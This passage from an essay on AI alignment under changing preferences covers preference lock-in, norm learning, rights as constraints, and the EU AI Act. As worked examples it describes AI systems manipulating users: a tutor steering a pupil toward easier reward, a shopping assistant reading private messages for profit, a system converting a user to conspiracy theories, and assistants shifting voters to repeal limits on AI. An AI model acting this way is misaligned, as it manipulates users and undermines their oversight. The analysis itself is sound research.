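The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the best plan will again be to play for a day and then work. Someone who always follows the best plan of the day ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

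Pitis proves that combining the values more carefully doesn't remove the problem. He requires the combined preference to be rational under uncertainty and *dynamically consistent*, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans is the same as tomorrow's. He also requires it to be indifferent between two plans whenever both people are. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum of the individual values, with the same weights in every state.

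Suppose the first person values two plans equally and the second doesn't. The combined preference between these plans then depends only on the second person, so postponing both by a day must shrink the combined difference in value by her discount factor. Swapping the two people's roles shows that the combined preference must also use the first person's discount factor, which is possible only if the two factors are equal.

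The solution is the history-dependent weighting described earlier, which multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor every day. After the first day in the example, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. The agent needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

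Applied to a society, this solution binds all later generations to the first generation's plan, and the influence of impatient people fades over time. Pitis himself objects that the present generation shouldn't be stuck with its ancestors' preferences. Treating all days equally isn't satisfactory either. The best policy that does the same thing every day is to work forever, but playing on the first day would make the first decision-maker better off and hurt nobody later.

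As a compromise, he proposes *historical discounting*. Each new set of weights combines a share $\eta$ of the weights carried over from the past with a share $1 - \eta$ of people's current weights. In a simulated example, people gradually stop wanting to play at once and come to prefer one day of play in every ten. The last column gives the value of the whole plan by the first day's preferences.

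| $\eta$ | Best plan | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Play once, then work forever | 3.200 |

With $\eta = 0.9$, the first generation gets 97% of the most it could have had, and later generations get the life they want. The first generation loses little by giving up control of the distant future because it cares little about it. A generation with strong wishes about how its descendants should live would lose more.

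Two conditions limit the result. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, so a planner has to overrule people who disagree about the facts. The example also assumes that the planner's actions don't change people's preferences. If they did, the new weights would reflect whatever the planner had taught people to want, and a planner using historical discounting would gradually adopt those preferences.

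### Collective lock-in

Opinions can also become uniform without a planner. Language models learn from what people write, and people learn from language models, so each can reinforce the other without anyone intending it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes that this loop can lock a population into false beliefs that new evidence hardly changes.

In the paper's mathematical model, one language model and $N - 1$ people estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person makes a noisy measurement. The language model combines everybody's current beliefs and broadcasts the result, which each person then combines with her own measurements. The language model gives each person's belief a weight of $\lambda_1$, and each person gives the language model's belief a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means the other's belief counts as much as one's own.

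People in the model make one mistake. They take the broadcast for independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs. Each time a piece of evidence travels from the people to the language model and back, its weight is multiplied by

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1 \lambda_2$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, this factor is 4. The earliest measurements count 4 times, then 16 times, then 64 times, and later measurements never catch up. The group becomes very confident in an estimate that consists largely of early noise. With both weights at 0.05, the factor is 0.25 and the echoes die away. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth with probability 1 if the factor is at most 1, and with probability 0 if it is greater. (The printed theorem refers to the average of a person's own measurements, which always converges to the truth, so it presumably means her combined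 belief.)

For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. But Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each individual less weight in a larger group. If the language model gives each of the 100 people a weight of 0.01, as in an average, the factor equals $\lambda_2$, so lock-in happens only if people trust the language model more than their own evidence. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the language model learns from sources other than its users.

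The researchers simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, to study opinions expressed in ordinary language. The same model played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported the summary back as expert opinion. The four topics came from a Reddit forum and included population decline and the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Another language model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1. On all four topics, the opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9, and the researchers report that this result was robust across eight runs. Opinions on Ginsburg started in two camps with an average near 0.5 and ended close together around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

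The simulation shows that such a loop can produce extreme agreement as well as a compromise. It is weak evidence about people, because all 100 participants were copies of one language model with instructions on how far to trust the authority. New evidence from outside might have slowed the convergence, but the participants received none.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with general concepts near the top. Their main measure of diversity covers only concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and is high if two of these concepts chosen at random are usually far apart in the tree.

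Over the year, this diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend on the three dates when a version trained on newer data replaced an old one. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change on those dates would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards all three times. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two of the falls were statistically significant. The fall in the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07).

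Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Three dates is a small sample, and a new version may simply attract different uses. The measure also covers only the subjects people write about, not their opinions. If everyone started arguing about immigration, measured diversity would fall even if their opinions moved further apart.

A system that tried to avoid lock-in would need some idea of how a society's values normally develop. *ProgressGym* (2024), an earlier project by Tianyi Qiu, Yaodong Yang and others, proposes learning this from history, using nine centuries of text and 18 language models that represent different periods. The project sets three tasks that alignment methods can't attempt if they assume fixed preferences: to follow values as they change, to predict moral progress, and to regulate the loop in which human and AI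 values influence each other.

Following and predicting values are easier to score than regulating the loop, because a historical record shows what people wrote next. But somebody still has to decide which changes were progress, such as the abolition of slavery, and which weren't, such as a century of growing intolerance. They will judge by present standards, which may contain the blind spots that the project is meant to correct. The texts also come from people who could write and whose work survived, so they are poor evidence of everyone else's values.

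Experiments could test the loop more directly. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen users. This would show how the answers affect those users, but not whether their changed opinions then influence the model through later training, because everyone's messages may help to train the same model. Testing the whole loop would require several separate communities, each with a chatbot that learns only from its own members, and enough time to retrain the chatbots several times.

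## Representing norms and rights

A method that learned each person's reward function and added up the results could miss norms and rights. For example, many passengers in a train's quiet carriage would like to make phone calls, but the norm is to step outside, and they follow it because the others would glare at them. If searching one woman's bag would make fifty other passengers feel slightly safer, the sum may favour the search, although she has a right to refuse. Designers can represent norms and rights in several ways, and the choice affects what happens when preferences change.

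### Norms as part of a learned reward

The simplest approach adds a term for the norm to the agent's reward. Peschl (2021) tried this in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* with a simulated robot in a burning warehouse. A hand-written reward encouraged the robot to spend time on one particular square, where it might, for instance, fight the fire. A second reward, learned from ten human demonstrations, encouraged it to pick up lost workers. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward and 0.9 on the other, the robot did both. The method assumes that the demonstrated norms are consistent with each other, and Peschl pointed out that real norms may not be.

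Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, therefore learned a separate reward function from each demonstrator and let one person decide how to combine them:

1. Fit a reward function to each expert's demonstrations. A policy tries to imitate the expert, and a second network tries to tell the imitation from the original. The reward function comes from the second network.
2. Add the hand-written reward for the main task, if there is one, and treat all permitted sets of weights as equally likely.
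3. Train a policy on the average of the weighted rewards. From its recent behaviour, pick two trajectories whose comparison would rule out the most sets of weights, and ask the person which is better.
4. Update the probabilities of the weights with the Bradley–Terry formula and return to step 3.

In one test, the agent had 75 steps to escort six lost people and earned reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. The simulated person always preferred to save more people and, if the numbers were equal, to spend more time at the extinguisher. Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

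| Method | People saved | Score for fighting the fire | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORAL | 5.76 | 40.08 | 25 |
| Single learned reward | 5.62 | 12.32 | 1,000 |

The comparison favours MORAL, which also had the hand-written reward and 50 demonstrations from another trained program.

A larger test included deliveries, people who needed help, dirty tiles and vases that broke if the agent stepped on them. One simulated expert helped people and the other cleaned, but both avoided the vases. Peschl and colleagues trained an agent on the rewards learned from these two experts and answered every question in favour of breaking more vases, but the agent broke fewer and fewer. MORAL doesn't allow negative weights, so if both learned rewards discourage breaking vases, no combination of them can encourage it.

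This protection disappears if any of the combined rewards leaves out the norm, as the hand-written reward for deliveries did. When deliveries had more weight, the agent broke more vases. Suppose that stepping on a vase makes room for one more delivery, worth 1, and that each of the two learned rewards counts the broken vase as −0.8. With equal weights, the shortcut is worth −0.2 and the agent goes around the vase. With a weight of 0.6 on deliveries and 0.2 on each learned reward, the shortcut is worth 0.28 and the agent breaks the vase. The agent is then trading the norm off against deliveries, with a penalty that depends on one person's answers.

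MORAL was an early method, and Peschl and colleagues tested it only in small grid worlds, using programs in place of people. It learns its reward functions once, from demonstrations recorded beforehand, so a change in the norm would require new demonstrations. Demonstrations also show what people do but not why. If everyone walks on the left of a corridor, they may be following a norm, or the left side may be shorter.

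### Norms as rules over histories

Some norms concern the order of events. Temporal logic is a formal language for such norms, which adds operators like "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The norm that customers pay before they leave a shop becomes

$$\neg\,\text{leave}\;\; \mathbf{W}\;\; \text{pay}$$

which means that the customer doesn't leave until she has paid. (The operator $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", also allows for a customer who never pays because she never leaves.) Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such languages for wishes that depend on the past, such as the wish to keep a promise.

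Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, trained robots with rules over histories. They write each norm in terms of roles, actions and objects, such as a buyer who pays with cash. A separate mapping links these to the people, robots and goods in a particular shop, so the same norm can be used again in another shop. At any moment, a history fulfils a norm, violates it or does neither. Applying their definition of "before" to paying and leaving gives these results:

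| What the customer has done so far | Status of the norm |
|---|---|
| Picked up some milk and is still in the shop | Neutral |
| Paid, then left | Fulfilled |
| Left without paying | Violated |
| Left, then came back and paid | Violated |
| Looked around and left with nothing | Violated |

The last row is a mistake, since browsing isn't theft. A designer could correct it by giving the role of buyer only to people who have picked something up.

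Tomic and colleagues turn the status of each norm into rewards that guide the robot's learning, so the robot again loses a certain number of points when it violates a norm. A designer could instead remove any action that would complete a violation, such as walking out with unpaid milk.

Explicit rules are easy to revise. If a shop starts letting regular customers pay monthly, someone can edit its payment rule and leave everything else unchanged. But many norms are hard to write down. People who agree that a stranger is standing too close may not be able to say what the right distance is.

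A formula also doesn't distinguish a norm from a preference. Klassen and colleagues point out that both can concern the order of events. The rule that dessert comes after the main course is written the same way whether it describes one diner's taste or her country's table manners. It is a norm if other people react when someone eats dessert first.

### Norms as what a group sanctions

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) calls a behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of sanctioning encourages it or discourages the alternative. A *sanction* is any expression of approval or disapproval, from a smile to a prison sentence. A pattern is *conventional* if people repeat it because of precedent. The definition covers only conventions that apply among strangers, which excludes the habits of a single family.

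Suppose 60 of 100 passengers make calls in the quiet carriage, 45 of them get disapproving looks, and nobody objects to silence. A method that learns from behaviour would classify calls there as usual, while one that learns from sanctions would classify them as inappropriate. If all 100 passengers wear dark coats but nobody would mind a yellow one, wearing a dark coat is a custom, not a norm.

Leibo and colleagues model each person's mind as something like a language model. To choose an action, people in effect ask what someone like them would do in that kind of situation. In one example, a hungry woman who likes apples sees an apple and a banana. She will probably eat the apple, but if she remembers that a friend asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. Remembering that eating apples is forbidden would probably influence her more strongly than the friend's request,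 and in many more situations.

In this theory, a sanction is information, and it can influence people other than its target. If you tell a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister doesn't hear you and isn't punished, but your friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave. A standard reinforcement learner, by contrast, learns from the rewards and punishments it receives itself.

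An AI system could learn norms by recording who objects to what, but its record would over-represent people who complain. If five out of 100 passengers make all the objections, the system also needs to find out whether the other 95 agree with them. People also enforce cruel and pointless norms as well as good ones. Leibo and colleagues say that nothing requires norms to be fair or efficient, so even learning them perfectly would not show that they were right.

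A widely used system might also change the norms it is trying to learn. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority won the whole group over to its convention once it made up about 25% of the members. A chatbot that expresses mild disapproval of the same thing in millions of conversations could have a similar effect, if people take its reaction as a sign of what others think.

### Whether norms come before preferences

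Many economists start with people's preferences and use them to explain norms. Leibo and colleagues reverse this order, arguing that a person's preferences result from her memories, her present situation and the norms of the groups she belongs to. In their view, when she says that she likes rock music, she is inferring from her past experiences what kind of person she is, rather than reporting a stored reward function.

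They therefore object that if someone chooses rock at one time and electronic music later, IRL can't model this as a change of mind, because it assumes a stationary reward function. The objection applies to standard IRL, but not to the methods that fitted changing rewards to the behavior of the mice in the labyrinth.

A defender of fixed rewards could also reply that the person was only finding out what she had liked all along. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who tries to infer the reward function of someone still learning to act well. They assume either that the learner's average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice or that her behaviour approaches an optimal Boltzmann policy. Under each assumption, they prove guarantees for some learning methods or show that no guarantee is possible. This work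 can explain how choices change while the reward stays fixed, but it doesn't cover a person whose taste changed.

A DR-MDP can represent a rock fan who becomes a fan of electronic music. It can contain one reward parameter for each taste, and its transition function can make the change more likely once her friends start going to clubs. This addresses the objection about stationarity. But a DR-MDP still describes her by a reward function at every moment, and Leibo and colleagues deny that reward functions are the basic unit.

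This may not matter much for predicting her choices, because a modeller can reproduce any choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. If she picks rock 80% of the time at home and 30% of the time in a club, the reward for rock has to be 1.39 higher than that for electronic music at home and 0.85 lower in the club. Leibo and colleagues claim, conversely, that their theory can reproduce everything that reward theories explain.

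They prefer their own theory because it is simpler. It needs one mechanism, and the modeller doesn't have to choose a reward function. But that mechanism is a language model that has absorbed a whole culture, which is a large assumption. The paper also reports no new experiment that would favour one theory over the other.

The disagreement matters more for evaluation. In a DR-MDP, the rock fan's reward function must assign a value to an evening in a club ten years from now. If she forms her preferences only when a situation calls for them, she may have no such valuation. Carroll and colleagues can partly answer this by defining her reward function as whatever the best learning method would produce, rather than as something stored in her head. The model then remains usable, but its reward values depend on where and how somebody asks her.

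Norms raise a further problem for DR-MDPs, because they depend on many people's behaviour and don't belong in any one person's $\theta$. Suppose an office assistant earns more reward when staff answer messages at night. It praises those who do, and soon all the staff expect it of each other. They still dislike answering at night just as much, so their reward parameters haven't changed. If the modeller has put the norm into the state, the test for influence incentives will miss this influence, because it compares only the sequences of reward parameters. To detect it, a developer would also have to compare the norms that develop when the assistant acts with those that develop under inaction.

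### Aggregated preferences as the wrong target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Micah Carroll, argue that an AI system shouldn't aim to satisfy people's combined preferences even if it could learn all of them. One reason is that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a comparison between two options doesn't record. Suppose two people prefer a short medical answer to a long one, one because she is in a hurry and the other because the long answer contains a mistake. Their votes count the same, but their reasons support different conclusions about other medical answers.

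The usual theoretical case for adding up preferences relies on Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes that every person can rank all the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that people sometimes can't. Someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a rich country without political freedom may find neither option better and yet not consider them equally good. A utility function can't represent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that majority preferences can lead to unjust treatment of minorities, and that AI developers with different interests are unlikely to agree on maximising everyone's combined preferences.

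They propose that each AI system should follow standards suited to its role, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. In their view, RLHF already works somewhat like this. Its raters typically judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, so their ratings are evidence about a standard rather than about what they would personally enjoy.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what the user wants, and it leaves hard choices to her. It lets her values develop without manipulating them and respects other people's values too. In Alice's case, this rules out soothing her worries about her health to get better ratings. If she simply grew tired of healthy food, though, the ideal doesn't settle which of her two requests to follow. A good assistant might remind her of her earlier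 instruction and then order the burger, or it might hold her to the instruction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also show how a reward that varies with context can encourage manipulation. Let $c_t$ be the context at step $t$, for example what the user has asked for. If a system maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} R(s_t, c_t)$$

it gains from moving her into contexts that give more reward. Suppose a tutor earns 4 for an hour of difficult mathematics and 9 for an hour of jokes. Over ten hours, it can earn 50 more by getting the pupil to ask for jokes. This is the same incentive as in a DR-MDP, with the context in place of $\theta$.

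As a remedy, they suggest a system with incomplete preferences. It would rank different ways of spending ten hours on mathematics but would have no preference between ten hours of mathematics and ten hours of jokes, so it would have no reason to steer the pupil from one to the other. They say it is still unclear how to build such a system on a large scale. Even without this incentive, a tutor could accidentally change what the pupil asks for.

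A defender of preferences could object that people will negotiate standards based on what they want, so the standards will still depend on preferences. This seems right, although negotiation, unlike a sum of ratings, lets people give reasons and raise objections. The harder problem is that AI systems may have influenced the participants beforehand. The participants may also agree on a standard that wrongs someone who had no say, which rights are supposed to prevent.

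### Rights as constraints

Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights are *side constraints*, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. He contrasted this view with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of violations. Suppose a mob will kill several people unless the authorities punish a man they know to be innocent. Minimising violations favours punishing him, but a side constraint forbids it. Similarly, an assistant that aims to minimise deception in general might deceive one user to stop another system from deceiving five, which a side constraint against deception would forbid.

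Critics find it paradoxical to care so much about a right and yet refuse to violate it once to prevent five violations. Nozick answered that people lead separate lives, so a benefit to others doesn't compensate the person who is harmed. He left open whether a right may be violated to prevent a catastrophe.

Reinforcement learning usually discourages an action with a penalty, so an agent that maximizes reward will violate a right whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. Suppose a shopping assistant can gain 10 points in extra sales by reading a user's private messages, and the designer sets a penalty of 50 for doing so. Reading the messages would lose 40 points overall, so the assistant leaves them alone. Later, the user develops a taste for luxury goods, perhaps with the assistant's encouragement, and reading the messages would bring in 60 points. The assistant now reads them for a net gain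 of 10, although the user's right and the penalty have not changed.

A longer horizon can also make a penalty too small. Suppose a system that maximises real-time reward loses 500 points whenever it shows Bob conspiracy theories against his current wishes. The penalty applies only to the first showing, because he wants to see them afterwards. Over seven steps, the penalty is enough to protect him. Over eight steps, converting him earns 600 points, or 100 after subtracting the penalty, compared with 80 for leaving him alone, so the system converts him.

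A constraint is supposed to exclude the breach however much it would earn. The standard model is the *constrained MDP*, the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The agent solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $c_t$ is 1 if the agent breaches a right at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $d$ is the limit. Many training methods still use a penalty, but they keep raising it while breaches exceed the limit. In the shopping example, it would have to rise above 60. Because the model counts breaches separately from rewards, the limit also stays the same whatever a point for the influenced Bob is worth compared with a point for the natural Bob.

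However, the formula limits an average. If the limit is 0.01 breaches per person and the system has 1,000 users, it may breach the rights of ten users, and it will choose the ten breaches that earn the most reward. In the experiments of Williams and colleagues, a language model learned to encourage harmful wishes only in the few users who rewarded it for this. If 20 of the 1,000 users are similarly vulnerable, a limit of 0.01 lets the system exploit half of them. The designer could set the same limit for each user separately, which would spread the risk more evenly but still allow ten breaches on average. The ten people whose rights the system breaches can't be said to have had those rights in Nozick's sense.

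Setting $d = 0$ comes closer. Since $c_t$ is never negative, its average can be zero only if breaches have no chance of happening. This may be too strict. If every message has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading someone, the assistant can't send any. A designer could forbid deliberate deception and accept a small risk of accidental misunderstanding, but would then have to decide which risks are acceptable. Nozick also recognised that risk was a problem for his theory and discussed it at length.

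### Sen's paradox

In 1970, Amartya Sen proved that even very modest rights can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either a prude reads it, a lewd man reads it, or nobody does.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
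| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt the lewd man, who likes the idea of the prude having to read it. Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book. The prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right rules out the option in which he reads it. The lewd man would rather read it than have nobody read it, so his right rules out the option in which nobody does. That leaves only the option in which the lewd man reads it, but both men would prefer the prude to read it. A rule that rejects any option that everyone likes less than another, as ParetoUD does for the selves of one person, can therefore reject the only option that people's rights leave open.

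Nozick's solution was to let people exercise their rights first and have society choose only among the options that remain. The lewd man then reads the book, even though both men would prefer that the prude read it instead. They could still agree that the prude will read it and the lewd man won't.

Sen's proof takes the two men's preferences as given, but an AI system might be able to change them. Suppose it persuades the lewd man that he would rather nobody read the book than read it himself. Nobody then reads it, each man has made his own decision, and there is no other option that both would prefer. This resolves the conflict without violating either man's right to choose his own reading. But that right did little to protect the lewd man, because the system influenced what he would choose. Protecting him would require a right that covers the change in his preferences.

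### Rights against being changed

Consent creates the same difficulty. People can usually waive their rights, so a designer might set $c_t$ to 0 whenever the user agrees to let the shopping assistant read her messages. The assistant then gains by getting her to agree, so it might spend a week persuading her that privacy is old-fashioned before asking for permission. The constraint protects her only if it also covers how the assistant obtains her consent.

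Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) directly concerns such influence. It protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and forbids coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief of her choice. States may limit how people act on their beliefs, for example to protect public safety, but may not limit the beliefs themselves, even in an emergency. In principle, freedom of thought is therefore very close to one of Nozick's side constraints.

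It is much less clear which kinds of influence violate this right, since teachers, advertisers and friends all change what people think. Ahmed Shaheed, then the United Nations special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, proposed in a 2021 report that the right includes freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts, but this leaves open which alterations are impermissible. The Covenant also binds only states, so users depend on their governments to pass laws against manipulation by companies.

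The European Union has passed one. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has prohibited anyone from placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that manipulates people, if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques that people are not conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort the behaviour of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
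3. They therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The second condition covers effects as well as objectives, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. But the word "purposefully" leaves room for argument if the system learned the technique in training and no designer chose it.

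Article 5 protects people's decisions, not their preferences as such. If deceptive videos lead Bob to refuse treatment for a serious illness, all four conditions may hold. If he only comes to enjoy the videos, there may be no significant harm, although he now wants something he would once have hated. An assistant that honestly encourages Derek to write poetry doesn't fall under the ban, however miserable he becomes. The third condition also requires an estimate of what people would otherwise have decided, which raises the same difficulties as the inaction baseline.

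The same article separately prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. It wouldn't automatically protect people like the gullible users in the experiments of Williams and colleagues, because gullibility alone isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities.

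For large companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The law is written as a constraint, but a company that cares only about profit may treat the fine as a price and compare it with what it would earn from the breach.

Representing a right against manipulation in a DR-MDP requires extra information, because the transition function gives only the probability that an action changes $\theta$. If an honest argument and a lie each persuade 30% of listeners to adopt the same view, the model treats them as equivalent. The designer has to label actions as honest or deceptive before a constraint can forbid the lie, and someone has to judge which label is correct.

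### Who may revise a norm or a right

Laws usually come with a procedure for changing them. Leibo and colleagues refer to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's "secondary rules", which are rules for making and changing other rules. Unwritten norms have no such procedure and change gradually as people repeat new behaviour. AI designers have to decide whether a system's limits should follow changes in laws and norms, and who may approve a revision.

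One reason to fix some limits permanently is that AI systems may influence the people who vote on them. Suppose 70 of 100 people support a ban on reading private messages, and assistants that would benefit from its repeal turn ten supporters into opponents each month. If repeal requires a simple majority, the ban ends after three months. Requiring a two-thirds majority delays repeal by only one month. Germany's constitution guards against a similar danger by forbidding amendments to some principles, including human dignity.

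But fixed limits can also protect injustice. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 to the clause that protected the import of slaves. Leibo and colleagues remark that a language model trained only on material from 1950 would have absorbed very different norms about gender and authority from one trained on material from 2025. If designers in 1950 had permanently fixed such a system's limits, they would probably have included some of the norms of their time.

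Limits can also become outdated even when people's values stay the same. A rule that lets anyone write to a politician works partly because one person can write only so many letters. If AI systems can write millions, the politician may no longer be able to tell what voters think, and people may want a different rule for the same reasons they wanted the old one.

The case for permanence seems strongest for the rights people need in order to revise everything else, such as freedom of thought and a fair vote. A society that gives these up may be unable to correct its mistake. Most other norms, including the manners of a good assistant, seem safe to revise as long as the system doesn't control the revision.

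An AI system could still help by pointing out where two rules conflict or by drafting alternatives for people to vote on. Its drafts might influence the vote, so a government could randomly assign some citizens' panels to work with the system and others without it. If the panels that used the system consistently proposed weaker limits on AI than the others, the government would have reason to examine the system's advice closely before adopting their proposals.
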